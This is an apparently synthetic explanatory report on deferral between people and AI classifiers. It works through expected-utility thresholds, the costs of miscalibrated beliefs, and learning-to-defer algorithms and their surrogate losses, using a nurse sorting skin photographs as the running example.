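# When people hand cases to an AI classifier: deferral rules and models of what users believe about the AI

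## Two ways to pass a case between a person and a classifier

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a mole "harmless" or "suspicious", or a forum message "acceptable" or "abusive". Many organisations give classifiers to staff who could do the same sorting themselves, so a person or a piece of software must decide whose answer counts in each case. Deferral means passing a case to the other party to decide. Machine learning researchers study deferral by writing rules that allocate the cases. Deferral is also a subject for decision theory and psychology, because in many workplaces the person using the classifier allocates the cases based on what she believes about it.

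Suppose a nurse sorts skin photographs into those a dermatologist should see and those that can wait. Alone, she is right on 90% of them, so her human accuracy is a = 0.9. A correct final decision is worth 1, and a wrong one loses 3, which is the error penalty β. Solving a photograph herself takes time and attention, which we count as a loss of 0.1, the solving cost λ. She also has a classifier, and accepting its answer takes no effort. Accepting a correct answer therefore brings 1 and accepting a wrong one brings −3, while solving a photograph herself brings 0.9 if she is right and −3.1 if she is wrong. The numbers are invented, but the payoff scheme comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). The average payoff over many photographs is the team utility. If she solves every photograph herself, the team utility is 0.5, because in ten photographs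 she gains 0.9 nine times and loses 3.1 once.

For each photograph, the classifier produces a label and a confidence, which is the probability p it assigns to that label (for example, "harmless, 0.95"). Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the labels are correct. A perfectly calibrated classifier gets 80% of the photographs marked 0.80 right. However, if 70% of the photographs show harmless moles, a program that returns "harmless, 0.70" every time is also perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell which moles are harmless.

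The rejector is the rule r that determines who decides a case, with r = 1 if the AI decides and r = 0 if the person does. It can be a few lines of software or just a habit of the nurse's.

### Who starts the hand-over

In machine-initiated deferral, the software processes every case first. It answers the photographs that its rule assigns to the classifier and sends the nurse only the rest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes online platforms moderating content this way, with an algorithm filtering out the plainly inappropriate posts and human moderators screening what remains. The usual reason is the volume of cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraud detection at online merchants, where thousands of purchases arrive each day and analysts have time to review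 perhaps 5% of them. If analysts had to open each purchase to decide who should judge it, they would already have done much of the work of judging it.

In human-initiated deferral, the nurse sees every photograph and either lets the classifier decide or decides herself. The law sometimes requires this arrangement by forbidding full automation of the decision. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) gives a practical reason for it: a person with the final say can adjust when conditions drift from those in the training data, and can catch errors that nobody foresaw. But the result then depends on how well she judges the classifier, and people trust machines both too much and too little. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such mixed systems, describes overseers who accept nearly every answer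 (over-reliance) and others who reject more answers with each mistake they notice, which can lead to under-reliance.

"Defer" can mean passing a case in either direction. In most machine-learning papers, it means that the machine passes the case to a person. In *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), a typical example, a learner either predicts one of n labels or defers to an expert, and deferral is simply label n + 1. But when Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) write about teaching humans to defer, they mean that the person passes the case to the AI. Each direction has been called the "reverse setting". Mozannar and Sontag (2020) used the phrase for an expert accepting or rejecting a classifier's decision, and the 2021 paper used it for software that learns when to defer to a human. The notation is also reversed between the two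 papers, since r = 1 sends the case to the expert in the 2020 paper but means that the human uses the AI's answer in the 2021 paper. This report follows the 2021 convention. Anyone comparing formulas across papers should first check which convention each one uses.

### With or without sight of the answer

Human-initiated deferral comes in two forms. In the setting of Bansal and colleagues, the nurse sees the label and the confidence first, then either accepts the answer or solves the case herself. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies the other form, in which the person hands over the case and lets the machine act "without reviewing its choice". Its examples include AI agents that shop or book tickets for a user, and cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. A driver cannot approve each movement of the steering wheel, so she can only decide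 whether to let the car drive on a given stretch of road.

A numerical example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose the classifier is right on 88% of photographs of small, even-coloured moles, a kind the nurse can recognise at a glance. Suppose also that it reports a confidence of 0.98 on half of these photographs and 0.78 on the other half, and that both figures are calibrated. Given the nurse's payoffs, letting the classifier decide is worthwhile when its chance of being right is above 87.5%.

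If she must hand over photographs without seeing the classifier's answers, she knows only that it is right 88% of the time on this kind. She therefore hands them all over and averages 0.52, barely better than the 0.50 she would earn by solving them all herself. If she sees the answers first, she accepts those marked 0.98, which earn 0.92 on average, and solves those marked 0.78 herself for 0.50, which raises her overall average to 0.71. Looking is therefore worth up to 0.19 per photograph to her, nearly twice the deduction for solving one herself. This gain is unavailable when nobody can review the answer in time, as in the car.

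To collect it, though, she needs to know whether the classifier is right on 98% of the photographs it marks 0.98. If it is right on only 80% of them, each answer she accepts brings 0.20 on average, where her own work would have brought 0.50, and she would have done better never to look at the number. So a nurse who sees the answers needs a reason to trust or correct the stated confidence.

In an unseen hand-over, the person cannot use that figure because it does not exist yet when she chooses. She needs a track record instead, sorted by features she can see before the classifier runs. Greenwood and colleagues assume that, for every group of cases that look alike to her, she knows whether the classifier's expected loss is lower than her own. They suggest she may have learned this from earlier hand-overs or from other users. This is a strong assumption for a new tool, or for a kind of photograph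 that turns up twice a year.

Seeing the answer may also change the nurse's own work. In the model of Bansal and colleagues, a user who chooses to solve ignores the recommendation, so her accuracy stays at *a*. Mozannar and colleagues let the person's own prediction depend on the AI's message. That seems more realistic, because someone who has just read "harmless, 0.78" sees the mole a little differently. Bansal and colleagues also expect real users to combine the AI's evidence with their own, and they treat the strict choice between accepting and solving as a first step. With an unseen hand-over, this problem does not arise, because the nurse judges the photographs she keeps without seeing the AI's answer.

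### From the reject option to learning to defer

The machine-initiated form is much older. Chow (1957), working on automatic character recognition, assigned weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, where a rejection is a refusal to name the character. He developed the idea in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes an optimum rejection rule and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. Later authors credit this paper with the form of the reject option that assigns a fixed penalty c to every rejection and a penalty of 1 to every error. The program should then answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident, so if the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 90%.

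Under this rule, the charge for a rejected case is c, however well or badly the person who receives it handles it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced this fixed charge with the loss that the downstream decision-maker actually incurs on each case, and called the result learning to defer. Their example is close to the nurse's work. A model trained to detect melanoma does badly on the non-pigmented kind, so a reject option would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty, and defer to the doctor on illnesses that she knows well.

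Madras and colleagues also prove that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every example. The nurse fits this case if she is right 90% of the time on every kind of photograph, because her expected loss is then constant and a single threshold on the classifier's confidence is enough to decide which photographs she should get. If her accuracy on non-pigmented melanoma drops to 60% while the classifier's is 70%, the single threshold sends her those photographs even though the classifier is more likely to get them right.

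Mozannar and Sontag extended the method to problems with any number of classes. They also introduced a training objective and proved that minimising it over all possible functions gives the best allocation of cases. Later work cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers multiple experts, experts who vary over time, and changing time series. In all of these methods, software chooses whether the classifier or a person decides each case.

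Bansal and colleagues' "solve" action corresponds to the defer action of the earlier work, in that the person ends up with the case either way. They observe that the system initiates the earlier action, whereas the user initiates theirs, based on a mental model of the AI. They add that the two can be used together. For example, a clinic could let software send the hardest photographs straight to the nurse and still have her accept or overrule the classifier on the rest.

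### What the nurse believes and what the designer writes down

Here, a mental model is what the user believes about where the AI is right and wrong. The nurse may think that the classifier is poor on hairy skin and fine otherwise, or that it has been unreliable since the clinic bought a new camera. In the opening chapter of *Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman described how people used pocket calculators. They pressed the clear key several times, even on machines that did not need clearing before a new problem, and some explained that the first press might not register. He concluded that people's models of their devices are incomplete, unstable and full of superstitions, which people keep because pressing an extra key takes less effort than working out whether they need to.

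Norman strictly separated the user's mental model from the scientist's conception of that model, which he called "a model of a model". A user model is of the second kind, a designer's simplified, formal description of what the user believes and how she acts on it. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report published by the National Academies, attributes much of the confusion about the term to authors who did not make clear whose model they meant. It also separates descriptive models, which approximate what the user knows, from prescriptive ones, which approximate what she should know. A designer needs a descriptive model to predict which answers the nurse will accept, and needs a prescriptive one as well to train her.

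A designer needs little of this for machine-initiated deferral, because the rejector is his own software and he can read off what it will do. For human-initiated deferral, Mozannar and colleagues explicitly define the rejector r as the person's mental model of the AI. The designer can change the classifier, the screen or the training, but he cannot set r, and the value of any such change depends on r. An error on a photograph that the nurse would have solved anyway doesn't change the team's payoff, but an error on one where she accepts the classifier's answer lowers it from 1 to −3. A designer with time to fix only one of two errors therefore needs to know on which photographs she accepts the classifier's answer, and he can't learn that from the classifier's accuracy alone.

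So the designer writes down an assumption about the nurse. He might assume that she believes the classifier's stated confidence and picks whichever option has the higher expected payoff, as Bansal and colleagues do, or that she treats all cases that look alike to her the same way, as Greenwood and colleagues do. A computer can optimise against such assumptions, but a given nurse may not behave as they predict. Norman thought the only way to find out what models users hold was to study the users themselves, through experiments and observation. If the designer assumes that the nurse goes by the stated confidence, when in fact she refuses every answer on hairy skin, he may spend months improving the classifier on photographs where she never uses it.

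## When handing a case over pays: the expected-utility rule

If the nurse always picks the option with the higher expected payoff, a designer can calculate which answers she should accept. Bansal and colleagues do this with the payoffs from the skin-photograph example, where λ is the solving cost and β the error penalty:

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 1 | −β |
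| Solve the case herself | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Utility is measured in units of the value of one right decision, so the clinic has to express the nurse's time in the same unit. If a right decision is worth ten minutes of her time and a photograph takes her one minute, the solving cost λ is 0.1. This table assigns no cost to accepting, but Bansal and colleagues note that a table with such a cost, or with a different reward, converts to the same form. The solving cost covers only the nurse's effort, not whether she likes being the one who decides.

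### From the payoffs to a threshold

Suppose the nurse sees the label and the stated confidence p before she chooses, and suppose p really is the probability that the label is right. If she accepts, she gains 1 with probability p and loses β with probability 1 − p:

accept: p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

If she solves the case, she is right with probability a, and she spends λ either way:

solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

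She should accept when the first amount is at least as large as the second. The −β appears in both and cancels:

(1 + β)p ≥ (1 + β)a − λ

Dividing by 1 + β gives the rule:

accept if p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

With a = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and β = 3, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.1/4 = 0.875. At a confidence of 0.85, accepting yields 4 × 0.85 − 3 = 0.40 on average and solving yields 0.50, so she should solve. At 0.90, accepting yields 0.60, so she should accept.

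If solving the case herself took no effort, the nurse would accept only answers at least as reliable as her own. Because it does take effort, she can accept answers that are less reliable by up to λ/(1 + β). Here 1 + β is the difference in utility between a right and a wrong decision, which is 4 for the nurse. One percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth 0.04 to her, so the 0.1 she saves by accepting makes up for a loss of 2.5 points.

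A higher error penalty makes each point of accuracy worth more but doesn't change the value of the time saved, so the time saved makes up for a smaller loss of accuracy. With β = 1, it makes up for a loss of 5 points, and the threshold is 0.85. With β = 9, it makes up for one point. With β = 99, it makes up for only a tenth of a point, and the threshold is 0.899.

The threshold never rises above a, however large β becomes. If the classifier is right 95% of the time and the nurse 90%, she should accept its answer even when an error would be disastrous, because she would make that error more often herself. High stakes are a reason to ignore the effort of solving the case, but they don't justify choosing the less accurate of the two.

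At the other extreme, the nurse should accept every recommendation once the threshold falls to 0.5, because a classifier with two classes picks the more probable one and so never reports a confidence below 0.5. With her accuracy and error penalty, the threshold would fall that far only if the solving cost reached 1.6, which is more than the value of a right decision.

### What a wrong belief costs

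The nurse acts on what she believes about the classifier, but her payoff depends on how often it is actually right. Let q be that true accuracy and t the threshold. If she accepts when q is below t, she earns (1 + β)q − β instead of the (1 + β)a − β − λ that solving would have brought. Since (1 + β)t equals (1 + β)a − λ, the loss per case is:

cost of wrongly accepting = (1 + β)(t − q)

Suppose the classifier displays a confidence of 0.90 but is right on only 80% of those photographs. The nurse accepts its answers because 0.90 is above the 0.875 threshold, and loses an average of 4 × (0.875 − 0.80) = 0.30 per photograph.

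The opposite mistake is refusing answers that are better than they look:

cost of wrongly refusing = (1 + β)(q − t)

If the classifier displays a confidence of 0.85 but is right 95% of the time, she solves those photographs herself for 0.50 each when accepting the classifier's answers would have brought 0.80, so she again loses 0.30 per photograph.

Both formulas apply only when her belief about the classifier's accuracy and its true accuracy fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If its stated confidence is 0.99 and it is right 88% of the time, she loses nothing from the 11-point error because she should accept anyway. If its stated confidence is 0.88 and it is right 86% of the time, she loses 0.06 per photograph from an error of two points.

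With a threshold near 1, a single wrong acceptance can lose much more expected utility than a single wrong refusal. The nurse loses 0.50 units by refusing an answer that is certain to be right, and 1.50 by accepting one that is only 50% likely to be right. Her total loss also depends on how often she makes each mistake. If she refuses a hundred answers that are each 95% likely to be right, she loses 30 units, the same as if she accepts twenty that are each 50% likely to be right.

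Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, examine false beliefs about the AI in a broader model in which workers can also check its output. When workers overestimate the AI, they hand over too much, and more of them end up doing worse work than they did without it. When they underestimate it, they do more of the work themselves, which reduces both the gains and the losses from having the AI.

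The nurse can also misjudge her own accuracy. If she thinks she is right 95% of the time but is actually right 90% of the time, she uses a threshold of 0.925. She then solves photographs on which the classifier is right 92% of the time instead of handing them over, and loses 0.18 in expected utility on each.

Bansal and colleagues warn that people who follow the rule can still lose a lot if they underestimate the harm of a wrong decision. Suppose the clinic sets β at 3 when a wrong decision really loses 30. The correct threshold is then 0.897, slightly higher than the 0.875 the clinic uses. But every answer the nurse accepts at a true accuracy of 0.88 lowers expected utility by 0.52, because the small gap in accuracy is multiplied by 31.

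### Handing over without seeing the answer

In an unseen hand-over, the nurse replaces p with m, her estimate of how often the classifier is right on photographs that look like this one to her. The payoff from accepting rises in a straight line with the probability of being right, so the average payoff over a group of photographs depends only on the classifier's average accuracy on them. The rule keeps its form:

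hand over if m ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Here a is her own accuracy on the same group. The loss formulas still apply, with q as the classifier's true accuracy on the group, but she now repeats any mistake on every photograph in the group. Suppose she believes the classifier is right on 90% of photographs of hairy skin, but it is right on only 70%. She loses 0.70 units on each photograph, so if she sees forty of them a week, she loses 28 units a week.

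Her estimate may also rest on very few cases. If she has handed over twenty photographs of one kind and later learned that the classifier got eighteen right, her estimate is 90%, which is high enough to keep handing them over. But a classifier that is right only 80% of the time would get eighteen or more out of twenty about one time in five.

### When the nurse is better at some cases than others

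So far we have assumed that the nurse is equally accurate on every photograph, as Bansal and colleagues do to keep the model simple. Without this assumption, each kind of case has its own threshold, calculated from her accuracy and effort on that kind.

Suppose that on common moles she is right 97% of the time and needs only a glance, so λ is 0.04 and her threshold is 0.96. On hairy skin she is right 70% of the time and needs three minutes, so λ is 0.3 and her threshold is 0.625. If the classifier is right on 95% of the common moles and 70% of the hairy-skin photographs, she should solve the common moles herself and accept the classifier's answers on hairy skin. If she used her average accuracy of 0.9 and the threshold of 0.875 for both, she would wrongly accept its answers on the common moles and solve the hairy-skin cases herself.

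This complicates a common finding about over-reliance. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which workers relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder, even where the AI was less accurate. That may be a mistake or the right choice, because people are also less accurate on hard tasks and need more time for them. An experimenter has to measure how well and how fast people do the same tasks alone before calling their reliance excessive.

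### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Calling a melanoma harmless is usually worse than sending a healthy patient to a dermatologist. Suppose a miss loses 9 and a false alarm loses 1. Let s be the classifier's probability that the mole is dangerous, and suppose the nurse is right 90% of the time on dangerous and harmless moles alike. Her options now yield:

accept "harmless": (1 − s) − 9s = 1 − 10s

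accept "suspicious": s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

solve: 0.9 − 0.1 × (9s + 1 − s) − 0.1 = 0.7 − 0.8s

Accepting "harmless" is at least as good as solving when s is at most 0.033, so the classifier must be about 97% confident. Accepting "suspicious" is at least as good when s is 0.607 or more. The nurse should solve everything in between. In general, with penalties β_m for a miss and β_f for a false alarm, the two thresholds are:

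accept "harmless" if s ≤ [λ + (1 − a)(1 + β_f)] / [a(1 + β_m) + (1 − a)(1 + β_f)]

accept "suspicious" if s ≥ [a(1 + β_f) − λ] / [a(1 + β_f) + (1 − a)(1 + β_m)]

If both penalties are 3, these formulas give 0.125 and 0.875. The 0.875 is the old threshold, and the 0.125 is the same threshold applied to the label "harmless", since a 12.5% chance of danger is an 87.5% chance of no danger.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds for machine-initiated deferral. The software decides cases below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer who is assumed never to err. The framework limits the number of reviews instead of penalizing each one. If all errors count equally, the best cases to review are those closest to s = 0.5, where the software is most likely to be wrong, so the review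 band is symmetric around 0.5. The nurse's band from 0.125 to 0.875 is symmetric for the same reason. With unequal error penalties, it moves to between 0.033 and 0.607. Muric and Minton mention unequal penalties but don't work out their effect. They do find that the band can be asymmetric when the goal is to maximize the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged.

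Engineers compared people and machines in this way well before the current work on deferral. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives an expected-value criterion for whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. The criterion uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the harms and benefits of their decisions, and how often failures occur. It compares the two on the task as a whole, so applying it is like deciding whether to hand over an entire batch of photographs without seeing them.

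The last of those inputs, the share of dangerous moles, is easy to forget. Suppose the penalties are still 9 and 1, the classifier misses 5% of dangerous moles and raises a false alarm on 20% of harmless ones, and the nurse misses 10% and raises a false alarm on 5%. Including her solving cost, the two options have equal expected utility when a quarter of the photographs show dangerous moles. The classifier should therefore take the batch in a specialist clinic where the share is higher, and the nurse should keep it in a general screening programme, where dangerous moles are much rarer, even though their error rates are the same in both settings.

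### Checking the answer before accepting it

Real users often do something between accepting and solving. The nurse might look at the region that the classifier marked and solve the photograph only if something seems wrong. Huang and colleagues include this option, and their model fits easily into the payoff table. Let c be the cost of a check and d the probability that it catches a wrong answer. If she catches one, she solves the case herself. Compared with accepting outright, checking changes her payoff by:

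(1 − p) × d × [(1 + β)a − λ] − c

The first part is the chance that the answer is wrong and she notices, multiplied by her gain from replacing that answer with her own attempt. For the nurse, that gain is 4 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 3.5.

Suppose a check subtracts 0.05 from her utility, half as much as solving does, and catches 80% of errors. Then she should solve when confidence is below 0.625, check when it is between 0.625 and about 0.98, and accept without checking when it is higher. At 0.85, checking yields an expected utility of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for accepting and 0.50 for solving. Her best option no longer changes at the old threshold of 0.875. But if the same check catches only 10% of errors, it is never the best option, and the original rule applies again.

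This calculation favours checking, because it assumes that the nurse never rejects a correct answer. In *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025), sixteen sleep technologists labelled short stretches of overnight recordings with sleep stages. On standard recordings, when the recommendation on screen was right, their final label was still wrong about 9% of the time. "Right" here means agreeing with the majority of the technologists, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

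A simulated user in *PA-User* (2026) makes a similar three-way choice about AI-generated content, but its third option is to discard the item. It picks the option with the highest expected utility, given its trust in the content, the stakes and the effort it has left. When the stakes are zero, it accepts everything because catching an error would gain it nothing.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people respond to these trade-offs. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When a suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

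The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. When people saw only the suggestions, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes than on small ones, as one would expect if checking takes more effort. Highlighting the path made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because the words were hard work to follow. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

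All of this fits the formula, since an easier check lowers c and a larger bonus widens the gap in payoff between right and wrong answers. But the mazes favoured checking, because every wrong explanation contained a visible flaw. A classifier can highlight a sensible patch of skin and still give the wrong label. In that case d is low, and making the explanation easier to read won't raise it.

### How much time the AI saves

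The solving cost λ is what the nurse saves by accepting an answer without reviewing it, so timing her unaided work is enough to measure it. Most recent studies instead measure the time people save when they see the AI's answer but must still review it, which is smaller.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant never responded. A reviewer must check several legal requirements against files that average 55 pages. The study's AI system recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages that supported it. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the system were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate than those without it. Reviewing a recommendation, including any rework, therefore took about three quarters as long as checking the requirement without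 the system.

Holm and colleagues found no such saving. On standard recordings, the technologists took 1.9 seconds per stretch without recommendations, 2.0 seconds with them, and 2.2 seconds when a recommendation was wrong. In the discussion section, the researchers claim a time saving of about 13%, but they base this on a difference of 0.3 seconds, which they give in the same section as the extra time that wrong recommendations took compared with correct ones. In the results section, they report that correct recommendations saved only 0.1 seconds on standard recordings and added 0.1 seconds on recordings from a device that patients fit themselves.

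The two results are compatible. Finding a clause in 55 pages takes minutes, and checking a quoted clause takes much less, so c is well below λ. If a person can label a recording in two seconds, though, reading a suggestion takes up much of that time. The recommendations were also poor because the experimenters had deliberately added errors. They matched the majority label on only 68% of the standard recordings, compared with 85% for the technologists working alone.

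A faster review can still be worse overall if accuracy falls. Huang and colleagues use data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without AI. With AI, her average time fell by about a third, and the share of cases she got entirely right fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. With an error penalty of 3, using AI is worthwhile only if the effort of reading one case without it is valued at more than 0.64 of a right decision. The accuracy difference is two cases out of 38, so it could easily be chance, and the researchers present the example as a way to fit their model to data, not as a test of it.

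The nurse and her clinic may also value time and errors differently. In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers choose what is best for themselves, and better AI can then make the institution worse off. Suppose the nurse is tired and has a solving cost of 0.3, and that she loses only 1 from an error, while the clinic still counts 0.1 for solving and 3 for an error. Her threshold for accepting the classifier's answer is 0.75, and the clinic's is 0.875. With a classifier that is right 70% of the time, she solves every photograph and the clinic's average utility is 0.50. If the clinic buys one that is right 80% of the time, she accepts every answer and the clinic's average drops to 0.20.

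## How learning-to-defer algorithms allocate cases, and what changes when the person decides

Suppose the clinic lets software allocate the photographs instead of the nurse. To choose between allocations, the software needs a measure of how well each one does. Mozannar and Sontag use the system loss, which counts the classifier's errors on the cases it decides and the person's errors on the cases she decides. Let x be what the software can see of a case (here, the photograph), h(x) the classifier's label, m the person's answer, y the correct label, and c an extra charge for using the person's time. With r = 1 when the AI decides, as before:

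system loss = average of [ r(x) × 1(h(x) ≠ y) + (1 − r(x)) × (1(m ≠ y) + c) ]

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

This loss counts an error as 1, whereas in the nurse's payoffs an error lowers utility by 1 + β. To put her solving cost on the same scale, we divide it by 1 + β, which gives c = λ/(1 + β) = 0.1/4 = 0.025. If she solves every photograph, the system loss is 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125. Team utility always equals 1 − (1 + β) × system loss, so here it is 1 − 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, as before. An allocation that minimises the loss therefore maximises team utility.

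Each case adds its own amount to the loss, so the best rule can treat cases one at a time. If the AI decides a case, the expected loss is 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the probability that its label is right. If the person decides, it is 1 − a(x) + c. The AI should decide when its expected loss is no larger:

1 − p(x) ≤ 1 − a(x) + λ/(1 + β), or p(x) ≥ a(x) − λ/(1 + β)

This is the nurse's own threshold. Mozannar and Sontag prove the version without a solving cost and note that it is easy to add a cost for consulting the person.

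The software and the nurse would therefore make the same choices if they had the same information, but their information differs. The software has to estimate a(x) from a record of the nurse's past answers, and its only information about the patient is the photograph. The nurse can talk to the patient and notice when she herself finds a case difficult, but she has to judge p from the number on the screen or from experience.

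### Fitting the classifier and the rejector

Fitting such a rule requires training cases with both a correct label and the person's own answer. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of chest X-rays, where the correct label might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the person's answer from a single radiologist outside that group. So the nurse at the clinic must label many photographs on her own before the software can send her any.

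One way to reduce this work is to predict her mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag tried this on small pictures of animals and vehicles, using real answers from online workers. They had those answers for only 5,000 of the training pictures, so they trained a program to predict where a person would err and used its predictions for the other 50,000. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of the test pictures, compared with 95.2% for an average worker alone.

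The simplest way to fit the rule is in stages. A designer first trains the most accurate classifier he can, then trains a second program to predict whether the person will be right, and gives each case to whichever has the better chance. The weakness of this method is that he trains the classifier without regard to the person. Suppose half of the photographs show common moles and half show hairy skin, on which the nurse is right 97% and 70% of the time, as before. The designer can build one of two simple classifiers:

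| | Common moles | Hairy skin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Classifier B | 75% | 85% | 80% |

Fitting in stages produces A, because A has the higher average. If we ignore solving costs, the nurse takes the common moles and it makes no difference who takes the hairy skin. The team is then right 83.5% of the time. With B, the nurse takes the common moles, the classifier takes the hairy skin, and the team is right 91% of the time. Joint fitting, which trains the classifier and rejector together on the system loss, can find B.

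This problem arises only because neither classifier is good at everything. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) prove that, for some set of cases and some person, fitting in stages adds at least 1/(d + 1) to the error rate, where d is the classifier family's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. A linear classifier with nine features has d = 10, so the worst case is at least nine percentage points. The bound shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible. They also point out that working in stages lets the designer train the classifier on photographs the nurse has never labelled. If he has a hundred thousand photographs and her answers on only one thousand, this may matter more than what he loses by ignoring her while training the classifier.

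### Why the software minimises a substitute

Training usually changes a classifier's weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. The system loss counts errors, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every label and allocation the same. The count stays constant until a label or allocation changes, and then it can jump, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives this as the reason that minimising the system loss directly is intractable for most families of classifier. Researchers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the count. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the system loss.

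The surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag treats "pass it on" as one more class. For each photograph, the program computes a score for "harmless", one for "suspicious" and one for "pass it on", and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax. If q(y) is the share of the correct label and q(pass) the share of the extra class, the loss on a training case is:

−log q(y) − 1(m = y) × log q(pass)

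The first term falls as the correct label's share rises. The second term is included only if the person answered correctly, and it falls as the share of "pass it on" rises. When the software is in use, it sends a case to the person if "pass it on" has the largest share.

An example shows why this reproduces the best rule. Suppose a group of photographs look identical to the software, 80% of them are harmless, and the nurse is right on 90% of them. Over the whole group, the loss gives "harmless" a weight of 0.8, "suspicious" 0.2 and "pass it on" 0.9. The shares that minimise the loss are proportional to these weights, at 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47, so the software passes the photographs to the nurse. "Pass it on" gets the largest share whenever her accuracy is higher than the probability of the most likely label. A more general version of the loss also accounts for her solving cost, by weighting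 each option by how far its cost is below that of the highest-cost option.

A clinic may also want the software's estimate of the nurse's accuracy, for example to change the solving cost later without retraining. When the training loss is at its minimum, q(pass) equals a/(1 + a), so the estimate is q(pass)/(1 − q(pass)). In the example, 0.474/0.526 gives the correct accuracy of 0.9. But training never reaches the exact minimum, and any q(pass) above 0.5 gives an impossible accuracy above 1, such as 1.5 when q(pass) is 0.6.

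Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that this happens often. They used the same kind of small pictures, sorted into ten classes, and simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test pictures. Even after they capped it at 1, the estimate was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

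Their alternative asks a separate yes-or-no question about each class, and another about whether the expert will be right, instead of making the classes compete. The estimated probability that the expert will be right is therefore always between 0 and 1. The method reduced the average error of this estimate to 3.0 points, and the whole system was as accurate or more so. The drawback is that the probabilities of the labels no longer add up to 1. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, later traced the fault in the earlier losses to their symmetric form, which treats "pass it on" like any other label. They built an asymmetric softmax loss that gives valid probabilities.

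### Linear rules and the exact method

Consistency is a guarantee about the best of all possible functions, but a real classifier comes from a limited family. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 simulations with linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. Their loss has an optional setting that makes the classifier ignore training cases the expert gets right and concentrate on the rest. Their method beat fitting in stages by an average of 6.4 percentage points with that setting, but it did no better than fitting in stages with the standard setting, the only one for which they have proved consistency.

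*Who Should Predict?*, by Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, proves that linear deferral rules can be hard to learn. Even when a linear classifier and a linear rejector exist that together make no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below one half, the rate of random guessing, unless NP = RP. Most computer scientists believe NP and RP differ. Without deferral, linear programming quickly finds a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists.

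The proof uses a person who answers "no" to everything. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when a case passes two linear tests. A perfect team of person and classifier sends every case that fails the second test to the person, who says "no", and has the classifier apply the first test to the rest. A fast algorithm for finding such a team could also recover two hidden linear tests from examples, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

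This result concerns the worst case, so a computer may still solve particular problems of moderate size. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form that commercial software can handle. For each training case i, the variable r_i is 1 if the AI decides and 0 otherwise, and t_i is 1 if the AI's label is wrong and 0 otherwise. The AI's contribution to the error is r_i × t_i. Products of variables are hard for such software to handle, but this one equals max(0, r_i + t_i − 1), which linear constraints can express. The designer can then add other constraints, such as a limit on the share of cases that go to the person or equal error rates for two groups of patients.

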